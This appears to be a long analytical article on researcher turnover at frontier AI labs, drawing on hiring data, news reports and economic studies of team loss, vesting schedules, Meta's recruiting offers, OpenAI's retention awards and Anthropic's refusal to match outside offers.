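Zeki's data show where people went but not why. The main evidence on their reasons comes from a few current and former DeepMind employees who spoke anonymously to Fortune. Nolan interviewed three current and two former employees for her article on Zeki's findings, and three current employees and one former one for an earlier article, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Some people may have been interviewed for both, and contented staff have less reason to contact a reporter. The interviews suggest possible reasons for leaving but can't show how common each one was.

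One complaint was that DeepMind had shifted from research to products. A former engineer said that anyone who arrived before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab but then had to build products for Google. Hurd, Zeki's founder, thinks researchers who disliked the change have increasingly left to start companies and taken friends with them.

Limits on publication were part of the same change. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had made it harder to publish, citing seven of the lab's current and former scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). According to the details quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the lab held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth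 releasing. One researcher said they could not imagine the lab now publishing the transformer papers. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

Hurd points out that the lab's hiring balance worsened as these rules tightened. But the timing is weak evidence, because rivals were growing and offering more money in the same years. Where people went is better evidence, and it suggests that wanting to publish was not a main reason for leaving. 39% of leavers went to OpenAI or Anthropic, which also keep much of their research private, so someone who left mainly to publish would be unlikely to choose either. But if freedom to publish used to persuade people to turn down better offers, DeepMind lost that advantage when it restricted publication, even if no rival offered more freedom.

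Staff also blamed low morale. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates by August, and some engineers said that Google had focused too little on coding while its rivals made rapid progress. The company had fallen behind for the second time in four years, and one engineer described long working weeks and burnout. Researchers who want to work on the best model have a reason to leave a lab that is behind, and their departures can set it back further.

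Another attraction was shares in companies that had not yet gone public. One employee described "a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs". This could explain why 39% chose OpenAI or Anthropic, though so could several other factors. It doesn't explain the 21% who chose Meta, which has been public since 2012, but Meta and Microsoft were making large offers. If people move to Anthropic for its shares, fewer should do so once it is public and its share price already reflects most of the expected gains.

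A smaller number left on principle. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the American military use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose, and more than 580 employees signed a letter asking it to reconsider. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, so the signatures don't show that hundreds of people came close to leaving. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June and named the deal as the trigger. His is one of the few departures with a clear public reason.

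London staff also worried that power was moving to Google's headquarters in California, where Kavukcuoglu works. Google denied this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. It responded to the departures by saying people regularly move between technology companies.

### Since August

In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and had no chance of catching up. DeepMind then released four Gemini 4 models in about 50 days, and by November it was challenging Anthropic for the lead on industry tests. Gemini researchers had pinned the SemiAnalysis article to their desks as motivation and later asked the firm to withdraw it, according to *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (财联社, 2026), a Chinese news agency's account of an interview with DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi,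 2026) attributes the interview to the Financial Times.

Kavukcuoglu said that departures by well-known researchers matter but are common in AI, and that these had not affected DeepMind's operations. He also said that the lab was still attracting impressive people from outside. He presumably has an interest in saying so, but at least one hire supports him. Barret Zoph, a co-founder of Thinking Machines who had returned to OpenAI in January, joined Google DeepMind in August, according to Keenable's list of 41 moves.

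Given the new models, the departures probably didn't cripple DeepMind, but they may still have done harm. Kavukcuoglu traced the recovery to decisions made six or seven months earlier, around April or May, when Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals were all still there. If DeepMind has since made worse choices about what to build next because they left, the effects would show up in later models.

Better results may also slow the departures. Morale has risen since the releases, so if low morale was a major cause, fewer people should have left in the autumn. Zeki's figures end in August and can't show whether departures fell after that.

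### Does movement mean scarcity?

Frequent moves between labs are weak evidence of scarcity on their own. A researcher who moves from DeepMind to Anthropic leaves the total supply unchanged. Labs bidding for too few people would cause frequent moves, but so would a fast-growing field that was creating many new jobs. Restaurants lose a far larger share of their staff each year than any AI lab, even though most people can learn to wait tables quickly. Low turnover is just as ambiguous, since researchers may stay because they have nowhere better to go or because their lab pays them a lot to stay.

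Growth in the companies' total staff is more informative, because moves among them cancel out. If Zeki's 23% a year refers to staff at its ten companies, they had about 17,000 researchers and engineers in August 2025 and added a net 3,900 over the next year. That increase had to come from universities, start-ups, other companies or other occupations. This growth supports Liang Wenfeng's view that the industry can find and train new people quickly, at least for ordinary research and engineering posts. It doesn't show how many of the 3,900 will be able to lead a large training run.

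For that smaller group, it would help to know how labs replace people who leave. If a lab can promote a colleague, the person who left was less scarce than their pay suggested. If it has to bid for a rival's senior researcher, the rival then has a vacancy to fill, and one departure can lead to several more. Google replaced Gemini's departing leaders from within, with a man who had joined DeepMind before Google bought it. Few labs have so many experienced people to choose from, and a start-up that loses four co-founders in a year may have nobody left who has done the job before.

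## What does a lab lose when researchers leave?

A lab that can quickly hire a replacement still loses something when a researcher leaves. The newcomer has to learn how the lab's systems work and whose advice to trust, and colleagues have to learn what the newcomer is good at. Liang Wenfeng told investors that talent isn't scarce, but that a stable team was the one interest he would not give up. These statements are consistent because the first is about the labour market and the second is about his own company.

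According to ChinaTalk, Liang repeatedly credited the teamwork of DeepSeek's staff, whom he calls ordinary people. Wu (2026), in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, translates him as saying that the company runs on a shared vision that nobody has written down. In The Low Down's translation, he says DeepSeek stands out in exploratory research simply because its staff spend time discussing it. Liang has a reason to play down individuals, because praising them would tell rivals whom to hire. But if he is right, DeepSeek could replace its whole staff with equally able people and still do worse.

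Departures can reduce a lab's research output even when there is no shortage of researchers. A hypothetical lab of 200 researchers fills every vacancy within days, but each new hire does only half a normal year's work in the first year and takes up another half-year of colleagues' time. The lab therefore loses one person-year of work for each departure. If 20 people leave each year, it loses 10% of its research. If 36 leave, roughly the rate implied by OpenAI's retention figure, it loses 18%.

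### What happens to the people who stay

The loss from a departure is hard to measure because people often leave teams that are already doing badly. Economists therefore study early deaths, which usually have nothing to do with how well a team is working.

In *Team-specific capital and innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) linked American patents to tax records and found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They paired each one with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents. They compared about 14,000 co-inventors of those who had died with about 13,000 co-inventors of the living matches. The two groups' earnings and patents followed similar paths before the death and separated only afterwards.

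Eight years after an inventor's death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, or about $7,000 a year. Their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15% lower. The gap grew gradually, partly because an invention can take years to patent.

Most of the loss seems to have come from the end of a working partnership. After an inventor died, their co-inventors applied for about 9% fewer patents on average, but only about 3% fewer when Jaravel and colleagues excluded patents made with the dead partner. Inventors at the same company who had never shared a patent with the person who died patented slightly more, perhaps because they had a better chance of promotion.

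After a co-inventor died, survivors earned an average of about $3,900 a year less, and the loss was about $1,060 greater for each extra year between the pair's first and last joint patents. Jaravel and colleagues conclude that two people become more valuable to each other as they learn to work together, and that a good match at the start matters less. The loss was also greater when the dead partner had been a higher earner, and there was no clear loss when the partner had earned much less than the survivor.

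The average pair in the study had fewer than two joint patents. Researchers at a frontier lab may work together every day for years, so losing a close colleague could lower their output by considerably more than 15%. But they also share code and experiment records that stay at the lab when someone leaves, which should reduce the loss.

An employer may be able to make up for much of the damage. In *Filling the Gap*, Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on the co-inventors of 845 inventors in Germany who died unexpectedly. The co-inventors produced about 2% fewer patents a year overall, and about 5% fewer if they worked for a different employer from the inventor who died. Those who worked for the same employer had no measurable fall in patents, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of 2.5%. These co-inventors were also more likely to be promoted and less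 likely to leave. Poege and colleagues think that an employer who has just lost an expert depends more on the others who know the work, who can then bargain for more resources or better conditions.

This is the best evidence that a well-run lab can recover from losing people, but departures still do some harm. The German figures leave out the work the dead inventors would have done, and an employer that gives the remaining staff more resources to keep them productive has to take those resources from something else.

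### Losing a source of ideas

A star scientist's death can hurt even people who did not work closely with them. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. It followed 5,267 pairs of a star and a coauthor on an American medical faculty. The coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% after the star's death and did not recover.

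Close and recent collaborators lost only slightly more than the others, a difference that could be due to chance. People who worked on topics close to the star's lost more than people who worked on less related ones. The star's connections to the main funding agency made no difference. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the collaborators mainly missed the star's ideas, because if they had mainly missed the star's skills, a replacement with the same skills could have filled the gap.

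The medical results may apply to the few people at an AI lab who choose what everyone else works on. If one of them left and 100 colleagues became 5% less productive, the lab would lose the equivalent of five researchers in addition to the person who left. But professors run their own groups and depend on outside collaborators for certain ideas, while a large AI lab may have several people who could take over. We can't tell from the medical figures how quickly the lab would find a replacement.

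Deaths are also an imperfect guide to the effects of resignations. A former colleague who has changed jobs can still answer questions, and Poege and colleagues note that much knowledge flows between inventors who used to work together. A team should therefore lose less knowledge from a resignation than from a death. However, AI researchers usually can't discuss secret methods with someone at a rival lab, and a researcher who leaves for a rival may help it catch up.

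### Do stars perform as well elsewhere?

A lab that hires a rival's star may gain less than the rival loses. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) tracked 1,052 leading stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996, using an annual ranking based on investors' votes. Analysts who changed banks usually stayed in the same city, covered the same industry and served the same clients, so any change in their performance was probably due at least partly to the change of bank. On average, their performance fell by about 20% after a move and had not recovered five years later.

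Some of that fall may have been a return to normal, because analysts attract the most offers after an unusually good year. But the fall depended on which bank they joined, which a return to normal alone would not explain. Analysts who left one of the six largest banks for a smaller one did worst. One of them spent three days getting information that an assistant at Merrill Lynch could have found in under an hour. Those who moved between banks with similar resources did worse for only two years, and those who moved to a better-equipped bank often had no decline.

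Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, also found no significant decline in performance among analysts who moved with members of their team, while those who moved alone were among the worst affected. This doesn't prove that the colleagues made the difference, because a bank that hires a whole team probably also gives it more support.

Bankruptcies are a better test because they force people to move whether or not another employer wants the whole team. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye found that American inventors who depended on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt. Inventors who moved to a new company together became more productive. But the new company still chose whom to take, so the groups that stayed together may have been the most promising.

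Both findings suggest that some moves between AI labs are much more disruptive than others. A researcher who goes from Google DeepMind to Anthropic still has plenty of computing power and good engineers, and might need only a short time to adjust. Someone who leaves for a small start-up may do much worse, at least until the start-up builds similar tools. A lab is probably hurt most when a whole group leaves for a competitor, which then gets both the people and their experience of working together. When Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel followed John Jumper to Anthropic, the company gained three people who had already worked together on AlphaFold.

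Hiring a star is also an unreliable way to replace one. Groysberg and colleagues found that the newcomer's group often did worse for several years, because colleagues resented the star's pay and extra resources. About 36% of the analysts left their new bank within three years, and another 29% in the following two. They recommend that companies develop their own stars, but warn against applying results from one profession too widely. This caution applies to AI labs, because investors' votes partly measure how well a bank serves its clients, and an AI researcher's success depends less on a sales team.

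### How long does a team stay whole?

Even a lab with good retention will rarely keep a team intact. SignalFire found two-year retention rates of 80% at Anthropic and 67% at OpenAI. If each of ten people has an 80% chance of staying for two years, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If each has a 67% chance, it is about 2%.

A team can lose someone and carry on, so counting the working relationships that survive is more useful than counting people. A team of ten has 45 pairs. If two people leave, 28 pairs remain, so the team has lost a fifth of its members but 38% of its working relationships. Hiring two replacements brings the team back to ten people, but 17 of its 45 pairs have never worked together.

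In practice, people don't decide independently. Suppose a team has a one-in-four chance of a serious setback, such as a cancelled project. Each person has a 50% chance of staying if that happens and a 90% chance if it doesn't. The average chance of staying is still 80%, but the outcomes for the team are more extreme.

| How ten people decide | Average number who stay | Chance that all ten stay | Chance that at least five leave |
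|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, each with an 80% chance of staying | 8 | 11% | 3% |
| Independently, each with a 67% chance of staying | 6.7 | 2% | 21% |
| Affected by the same setback, with an 80% chance on average | 8 | 26% | 16% |

When members' decisions to leave are correlated, the team is more than twice as likely to stay whole and about five times as likely to lose at least half its members as it would be if they decided independently at the same average rate. A lab could therefore report an excellent overall retention rate even though a few of its teams had collapsed.

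AI researchers may leave together for several reasons. Some take friends with them, as Tom Hurd of Zeki Data said of the people leaving DeepMind to found companies. Others react to the same bad news or receive offers from the same rival. Good colleagues also make a job more attractive. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What It Takes to Make ‘Star’ Hires Pay Off* reports that stock analysts with better colleagues were less likely to leave, especially if they were top performers themselves. So losing one good researcher can make it more likely that another will leave.

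Among the German inventors, by contrast, the death of a co-inventor made people at the same employer less likely to leave. A resignation can also open up a promotion that persuades someone to stay. But unlike a death, a resignation can lead to more departures, because a researcher who has just joined a rival can offer former colleagues jobs and knows which of them the rival should hire next. A lab that loses a senior researcher may have only a few weeks to offer the rest of the team something better.

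### AlphaFold2 and Gemini

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 team shows how little a retention rate can reveal about a team. According to Nolan, 13 of the 29 people named on the AlphaFold2 paper have left DeepMind. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* puts the share much lower, at almost a quarter, based on a Financial Times report. The two counts may cover different people, since the lower one appears to combine the author lists from more than one AlphaFold paper.

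The team lost people about as fast as DeepMind as a whole. The paper came out in July 2021, about five years before Zeki counted 13 departures. SignalFire's figure implies that DeepMind loses about 12% of its people a year, and at that rate between 13 and 14 of the authors would have left by then.

DeepMind itself broke up much of the rest of the team by moving most of the original authors to other work, including Gemini, enzyme design, genomics and nuclear fusion, or to its sister company Isomorphic Labs. These people may still count as retained, although they no longer work together on AlphaFold. DeepMind keeps their general skill and knowledge of its systems, and it could reunite them more easily than if they had joined rivals.

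DeepMind may have lost little by breaking up the AlphaFold team, because the team had largely done what it set out to do. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, the computational biologist Debora Marks says she would have done the same: "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" John Moult, who co-founded the contest that AlphaFold2 won, doubts that the change will slow the field, since other groups now develop their own versions. But he also lists unsolved problems, such as predicting how a protein changes shape as it works. The old team might have been unusually good at solving these, which is harder to find out now that DeepMind has split it up.

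Gemini is a harder case because work on it was far from finished. Some people at Google partly blamed low morale for the delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), but the departures could have caused the delay or resulted from it. The strong Gemini 4 models that followed don't settle the matter, because the lab made some of the decisions behind them before Gemini's co-leads left.

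Separating cause from effect would require looking at what happened to a lab's models after people left for reasons unrelated to its progress, as in the studies of early deaths. Even that comparison would give only a rough answer, because there are so few frontier labs and their computing power differs so much.

### What movement brings

Researchers who change labs spread useful methods. Suppose two labs each know a different way to cut the computing needed for an experiment by 10%. If each hires a researcher who brings the other's method, both labs can combine the two methods and save another 10%. Both benefit unless the disruption to their teams outweighs the saving. But neither gains on the other, so a lab that cares mainly about staying ahead has little reason to welcome such exchanges, even when they speed up research overall.

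When researchers change labs, the field can benefit while the lab they leave is worse off. If only one researcher moves, the new employer learns a method and the old one loses its lead. The law restricts what people can take with them, but it is much easier to forbid someone to copy a file than to stop them using their judgement about which experiments will fail.

Moving can also put people in jobs that suit them better. A researcher who can't get enough chips to test an idea at one lab may find a manager elsewhere who will provide them. The evidence from the stock analysts supports this argument only weakly, because those who moved to better-equipped banks performed as well as before but no better. The inventors who moved together after a bankruptcy did improve.

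New combinations of people may also produce more original work. In *Fresh teams are associated with original and multidisciplinary research* (2021), An Zeng and colleagues measured how many members of a scientific team had not worked together before. Papers by fresher teams tended to be more original, especially when the teams were large. They counted a paper as original if later researchers cited it without also citing the work it built on. The result is only a correlation, and scientists may form new teams because they already have an unusual idea that their old colleagues can't help with.

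Newcomers can also benefit from a star's absence. After 452 eminent biomedical scientists died early, researchers who had not previously worked in their fields contributed more, and the additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Established leaders may discourage rival approaches even while they help their own collaborators. If the same happens at AI labs, a famous researcher's departure could hurt the projects they led but also make room for ideas they would have rejected.

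A lab can get some of this freshness by moving researchers between teams, without losing anyone. When DeepMind moved AlphaFold researchers to Gemini and nuclear fusion, it broke up old partnerships but gave other teams people with different experience. Whether such moves are wise depends on the work. People exploring a new idea may benefit from unfamiliar colleagues, but people running an expensive training job need to know immediately whom to contact when something goes wrong.

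## Can pay and equity hold a research team together?

Labs try to keep researchers mainly with money. Much of this comes as company shares, which employees earn gradually and lose if they leave too soon. Since 2025, Meta has made very large offers to researchers at other labs, OpenAI has raised its own staff's compensation, and Anthropic has refused to match outside offers. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up, relied largely on equity stakes that might one day be worth billions.

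### How vesting holds people

Vesting is the schedule by which promised shares or options come to belong to an employee. An option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the option is granted, so it gains value only if the share price rises. American technology companies commonly spread vesting over four years. Nothing vests until the end of the first year, known as the cliff, when a quarter of the grant vests at once. The rest vests monthly.

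The table shows what a researcher who joined with $4 million of shares on this schedule would give up by leaving.

| Time of departure | Part of the grant kept | Loss at the original share price | Loss if the share price has risen tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | None | $4 million | $40 million |
| 12 months | 25% | $3 million | $30 million |
| 2 years | 50% | $2 million | $20 million |
| 3 years | 75% | $1 million | $10 million |
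| 4 years | All | Nothing | Nothing |

A researcher 11 months into the job has a strong reason to stay, because another month brings $1 million in shares. After that, the researcher has steadily less to lose by leaving, unless the lab makes new grants or the share price rises. If the price rises tenfold, a researcher with a year of vesting left would lose $10 million by leaving, more than the whole grant was originally worth. A rival can still hire the researcher by paying for the lost shares, so vesting makes poaching more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

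In *The Option to Quit* (2018), Serdar Aldatmaz, Paige Ouimet and Edward Van Wesep found that when American companies made a large grant of options to ordinary staff, fewer people left at first. Departures then rose in the third year by about as much as they had fallen, so the options had mostly delayed them. A delay can be valuable to an AI lab, since a year or two may be enough to complete a large training project.

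Vested equity can also tie people to a private company because it is hard to sell. Employees who leave often have about 90 days to exercise their options or lose them, and may owe tax on gains they can't yet turn into cash. This hold disappears once the company goes public and staff can sell freely.

### Meta's recruiting drive

Meta was already losing researchers before it began bidding for other labs' staff. Its 2023 paper on Llama, its family of open models, had 14 authors, only three of whom still worked at Meta in August 2025, according to Jackson. Llama 4 had disappointed many developers that April. In June, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its own AI work. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, began contacting researchers at rival labs himself.

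The best-known figure comes from a competitor of Meta, OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said Meta was offering $100 million signing bonuses and even more in yearly pay. Meta replied that only a few leadership posts came with $100 million, and that this was total compensation, according to 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026). Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta with two colleagues, denied receiving a $100 million signing bonus.

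Later reports gave larger sums. Wired reported in July that Meta had offered some researchers up to $300 million over four years. Meta said the press had misrepresented the size and structure of its packages. According to the New York Times, Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down a Meta offer of about $125 million over four years and then accepted one of about $250 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, had declined a Meta package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years if Meta's shares did extremely well. Meta called that account inaccurate. Tulloch joined Meta in October on terms that are not public.

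The totals are a poor guide to how strongly an offer would hold someone. If a $300 million package pays $100 million in the first year and the rest over the next three, a researcher who leaves on the first anniversary gives up $200 million. If all of it vests in the first year, a researcher who leaves then gives up nothing. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that Google and Meta offered faster vesting, which let some researchers turn shares into cash within months. Faster vesting makes an offer more attractive but gives the recruit less reason to stay.

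By August 2025 Meta had hired more than 50 people for the new group, including over 20 from OpenAI and at least 13 from Google, according to the Wall Street Journal. Even if their pay averaged $100 million each over four years, which is probably too high, they would have cost Meta about $1.25 billion a year. Meta spent about $70 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, so the researchers would have been worth hiring if they made that spending 2% more productive.

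Two of them, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, went back to OpenAI after less than a month, Wired reported. Shengjia Zhao, one of ChatGPT's creators, threatened to return too before Meta named him chief scientist of the new group, according to the Financial Times.

Meta kept reorganising while the recruits settled in. At the end of June it announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo that named 11 important recruits. In August it divided the group into four and paused most hiring, and in October it cut jobs in the rest of the AI division. Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's older research lab, announced in November that he was leaving to start a company.

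More recruits left in 2026, at least two of them after helping to launch new models. Jiahui Yu, one of the 11 people named in the memo, announced in August that he would start a company. He had been at Meta about 14 months, and his team had released Muse Spark, a model that handles images as well as text. Yu probably received one of the $100 million packages, according to 智东西, but nobody has confirmed it. Ruoming Pang had also left. Meta had hired him from Apple for more than $200 million, according to Bloomberg. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Tulloch delayed his departure until Meta had launched its new Muse models and assistant that September. His reasons are unclear.

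Meta could still attract people. Luke Metz, another Thinking Machines co-founder, joined from OpenAI in August 2026, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). The offers worked less well as a way to build a lasting team, but if Meta mainly wanted help rebuilding its models, a year of Yu's or Tulloch's work may have been enough.

Meta's models had not caught up by late 2026. In November the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 points on its overall index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The score does not cover a second version, Muse Wonder Full.

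The 21-point gap is weak evidence that the hiring failed. Meta was behind when it started hiring, and nobody knows how its models would have scored without the recruits. It also changed its managers, data and computing plans in the same period, and any of these could have affected the result. Anthropic was hiring heavily too. Some of the benefit to Meta may not appear in its own score, because taking 20 people from OpenAI could have slowed a rival.

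### OpenAI's awards to its own staff

OpenAI responded to Meta's offers within weeks. In August 2025, The Verge reported that OpenAI was giving special awards to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, roughly a third of its staff. The most sought-after researchers would get several million dollars, and engineers typically hundreds of thousands. OpenAI would pay the awards in quarterly instalments over two years, in cash, shares or both, so anyone who left would lose the remaining instalments.

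Such awards are expensive because most of the money goes to people who would have stayed anyway. Suppose OpenAI gave 1,000 people awards averaging $500,000, and this cut the share who leave each year from about 18% to 12%. About 100 fewer people would leave over the two years. After subtracting the instalments that departing staff forfeit, the company would spend about $430 million, or more than $4 million for each departure it prevented. That could still be worthwhile for a lab whose rivals are offering the same people much more.

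In October 2025, OpenAI let current and former employees sell $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a $500 billion valuation. Sales like this let staff get cash without having to wait for a stock market listing or move to a public company. They also make it easier for staff to retire or start a company. Employees sold less than the $10 billion-plus that OpenAI had authorised, possibly because many preferred to keep their shares.

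OpenAI also shortened the wait before new employees' shares begin to vest from twelve months to six in April 2025, and removed it in December, the Wall Street Journal reported. Ending the wait helps with recruiting, because a newcomer who loses the job after four months keeps some shares, but it also removes a reason to stay for six months.

OpenAI hasn't published figures that would show whether these measures kept more people. Three well-known researchers, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, did return from Thinking Machines in January 2026, and a former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that people there were getting "insane packages" to come back. But by the end of August, less than eight months after returning, Zoph had moved to Google DeepMind and Metz to Meta.

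If the 2025 awards work like the option grants that Aldatmaz and colleagues studied, departures should rise when the last instalments arrive in the second half of 2027. OpenAI could prevent that with another round of awards, but staff might then come to expect one every two years.

### Anthropic's refusal to match offers

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in summer 2025 that he would not match Meta's offers. Anthropic assigns each recruit to a level with a set pay range and doesn't negotiate the level. Amodei argued that it would be unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Mark Zuckerberg happened to pick that person. He said that several employees had turned Meta down, some without talking to Zuckerberg. At least two others, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, reportedly left for Meta.

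Fairness also matters for practical reasons. Suppose a lab has 100 equally good researchers who each earn $2 million a year, and ten of them get offers of $20 million. Matching those ten offers would add $180 million a year to payroll and give the other 90 a grievance. Raising everyone to $20 million would add $1.8 billion. Matching only the ten offers may not stay cheaper for long, because the other 90 would learn that they can get a raise by finding an outside offer.

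The economists Fabien Postel-Vinay and Jean-Marc Robin studied that last problem in *To Match or Not to Match?* (2004). They showed that a company can gain by committing in advance never to match outside offers. It loses some people it could have kept at a profit, but the others spend less effort looking for offers. The commitment only works if employees believe it, which is probably why Amodei made his refusal public.

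But Anthropic does pay well. Fore reports in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that it advertised base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for senior software engineers in late 2026. Its staff have gained far more from their shares. The company was worth $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and $1.5 trillion when it listed on 19 November 2026, about 24 times as much. The share price rose by less, because Anthropic had issued new shares to raise money.

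The rising share price partly made up for Amodei's refusal to match outside offers. If a researcher received $1 million of shares in March 2025, vesting over four years, and each share became 20 times as valuable by the listing, the grant would have gone from paying $250,000 a year to paying $5 million a year. A rival would then have to beat $5 million a year plus salary, even though Anthropic had never changed the contract.

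In *Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?* (2004), the economist Paul Oyer argued that retention is a main reason for giving shares to ordinary employees. Shares are a poor reward for effort because one engineer can hardly affect the share price. But the price tends to rise when competitors are also doing well and bidding for staff, so pay rises when employees are most likely to get other offers, without anyone having to renegotiate.

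### How much does the share price explain?

SignalFire's retention figures mostly cover a period before the steepest rise in Anthropic's value. If rising share prices explained retention, the companies whose value grew fastest between early 2023 and early 2025 should have kept the most people.

| Company | Approximate growth in value, early 2023 to early 2025 | Recruits who stayed two years |
|---|---|---|
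| Anthropic | 15 times | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5 times | 67% |
| Meta | 5 times | 64% |
| Google DeepMind (owned by Alphabet) | 2 times | 78% |

DeepMind kept almost as many people as Anthropic, although Alphabet's share price only doubled. Meta kept the fewest, partly because it made large job cuts, even though its share price rose about fivefold. Four companies are too few to rule out a strong effect of equity gains on retention, but something else must explain much of the difference between DeepMind and OpenAI.

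The share price has probably mattered more since 2025, because the sums are so large. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to its listing documents. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports that staff held around 1.8 billion options with an average purchase price of $2.91 and over 1.1 billion other share awards. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, values these holdings at $232 billion at the listing price of $83, or about $44 million per employee.

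Most employees have much less than that. Cameron quotes an estimate that up to 2,800 people hold more than $10 million and about 600 hold more than $100 million. The typical employee therefore has around $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. The averages may also include unvested shares, which staff would lose by leaving.

Employees' equity gains depend heavily on when they joined. Anthropic had 300 employees in late 2023, according to Pasricha, so at least 94% of the current staff arrived later. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* put the company's value at almost $1 trillion around the start of June 2026. Someone who joined that month, as the Nobel laureate John Jumper did, would have seen their equity gain about 50% by November. A researcher who joined after the listing has had no such windfall, so a rival can more easily outbid Anthropic for them.

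In the filing, Anthropic warned investors that competition to hire and retain qualified people was "exceptionally intense" and had recently become much more so. Companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence that Anthropic expects many departures. But it confirms that the company with the best retention figures still considers keeping staff difficult.

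### What happens when staff can sell?

On the day Anthropic listed, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether many newly rich employees would leave. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* had reported earlier that the company was considering unusually long lock-ups, periods when existing shareholders may not sell. Under the final terms, staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results.

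These limits delay selling more than they prevent leaving. Someone who resigns normally keeps vested shares and can sell them when the lock-up allows. Unvested shares are a better reason to stay. They are just as valuable after the listing as before, but wealthier employees need them less. Another $5 million matters much less to someone with $40 million in the bank than to someone with a mortgage.

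Research on earlier listings suggests that going public could weaken Anthropic's research team. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Shai Bernstein compared American companies that went public with others that applied to list but withdrew after the stock market happened to fall. Skilled inventors were more likely to leave the companies that listed, and those who stayed did less original work. These companies' later patents received about 40% fewer citations than they would have if the companies had stayed private. But the listed companies also attracted new inventors and bought more technology from outside.

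Anthropic's case may turn out differently. The companies Bernstein studied were much smaller, and some of their inventors left when managers became more cautious under scrutiny from shareholders. But Anthropic's ordinary shareholders have little control over the company. Its researchers may also want to stay for what they regard as the most important years of AI development. The first good evidence will come in 2027, once staff have been able to sell nearly half of their shares.

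### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab raised about $2 billion in July 2025, a record for a company's first funding round, at a valuation of $12 billion. Late that year it was in talks to raise more at a valuation of $50 billion. Despite its funding, the company could not keep its founding team together.

Tulloch left first, for Meta, and Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. According to an OpenAI memo, Murati had dismissed Zoph two days after he told her he was considering leaving. At least two more researchers left the same week. In July Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave, citing her health and her wish for a more focused job. A few days later, she was reported to be rejoining OpenAI.

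Going by the reasons she gave, money doesn't explain every departure. A co-founder has to raise funds, manage people and find customers as well as do research, and a large lab can offer a research job without the other duties. The report about OpenAI is consistent with her account, since the new job was evidently narrower than the old one.

For the others, money was probably important. A young lab can't afford many cash packages worth millions. Paying 50 researchers $10 million each would use a quarter of $2 billion in one year, before buying any computing power. The lab has to offer shares instead, and those are riskier than shares in Meta or Google. OpenAI and Anthropic were also closer to a stock market listing, so their staff could expect to sell their shares much sooner.

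A founder might accept a cash offer that is smaller than the average value of their stake. Suppose a founder owns 1% of a start-up and thinks it has a one-in-five chance of becoming worth $50 billion, but will otherwise be worth almost nothing. The stake is worth about $100 million on average, but it will probably pay almost nothing, so many people would take $80 million in cash instead.

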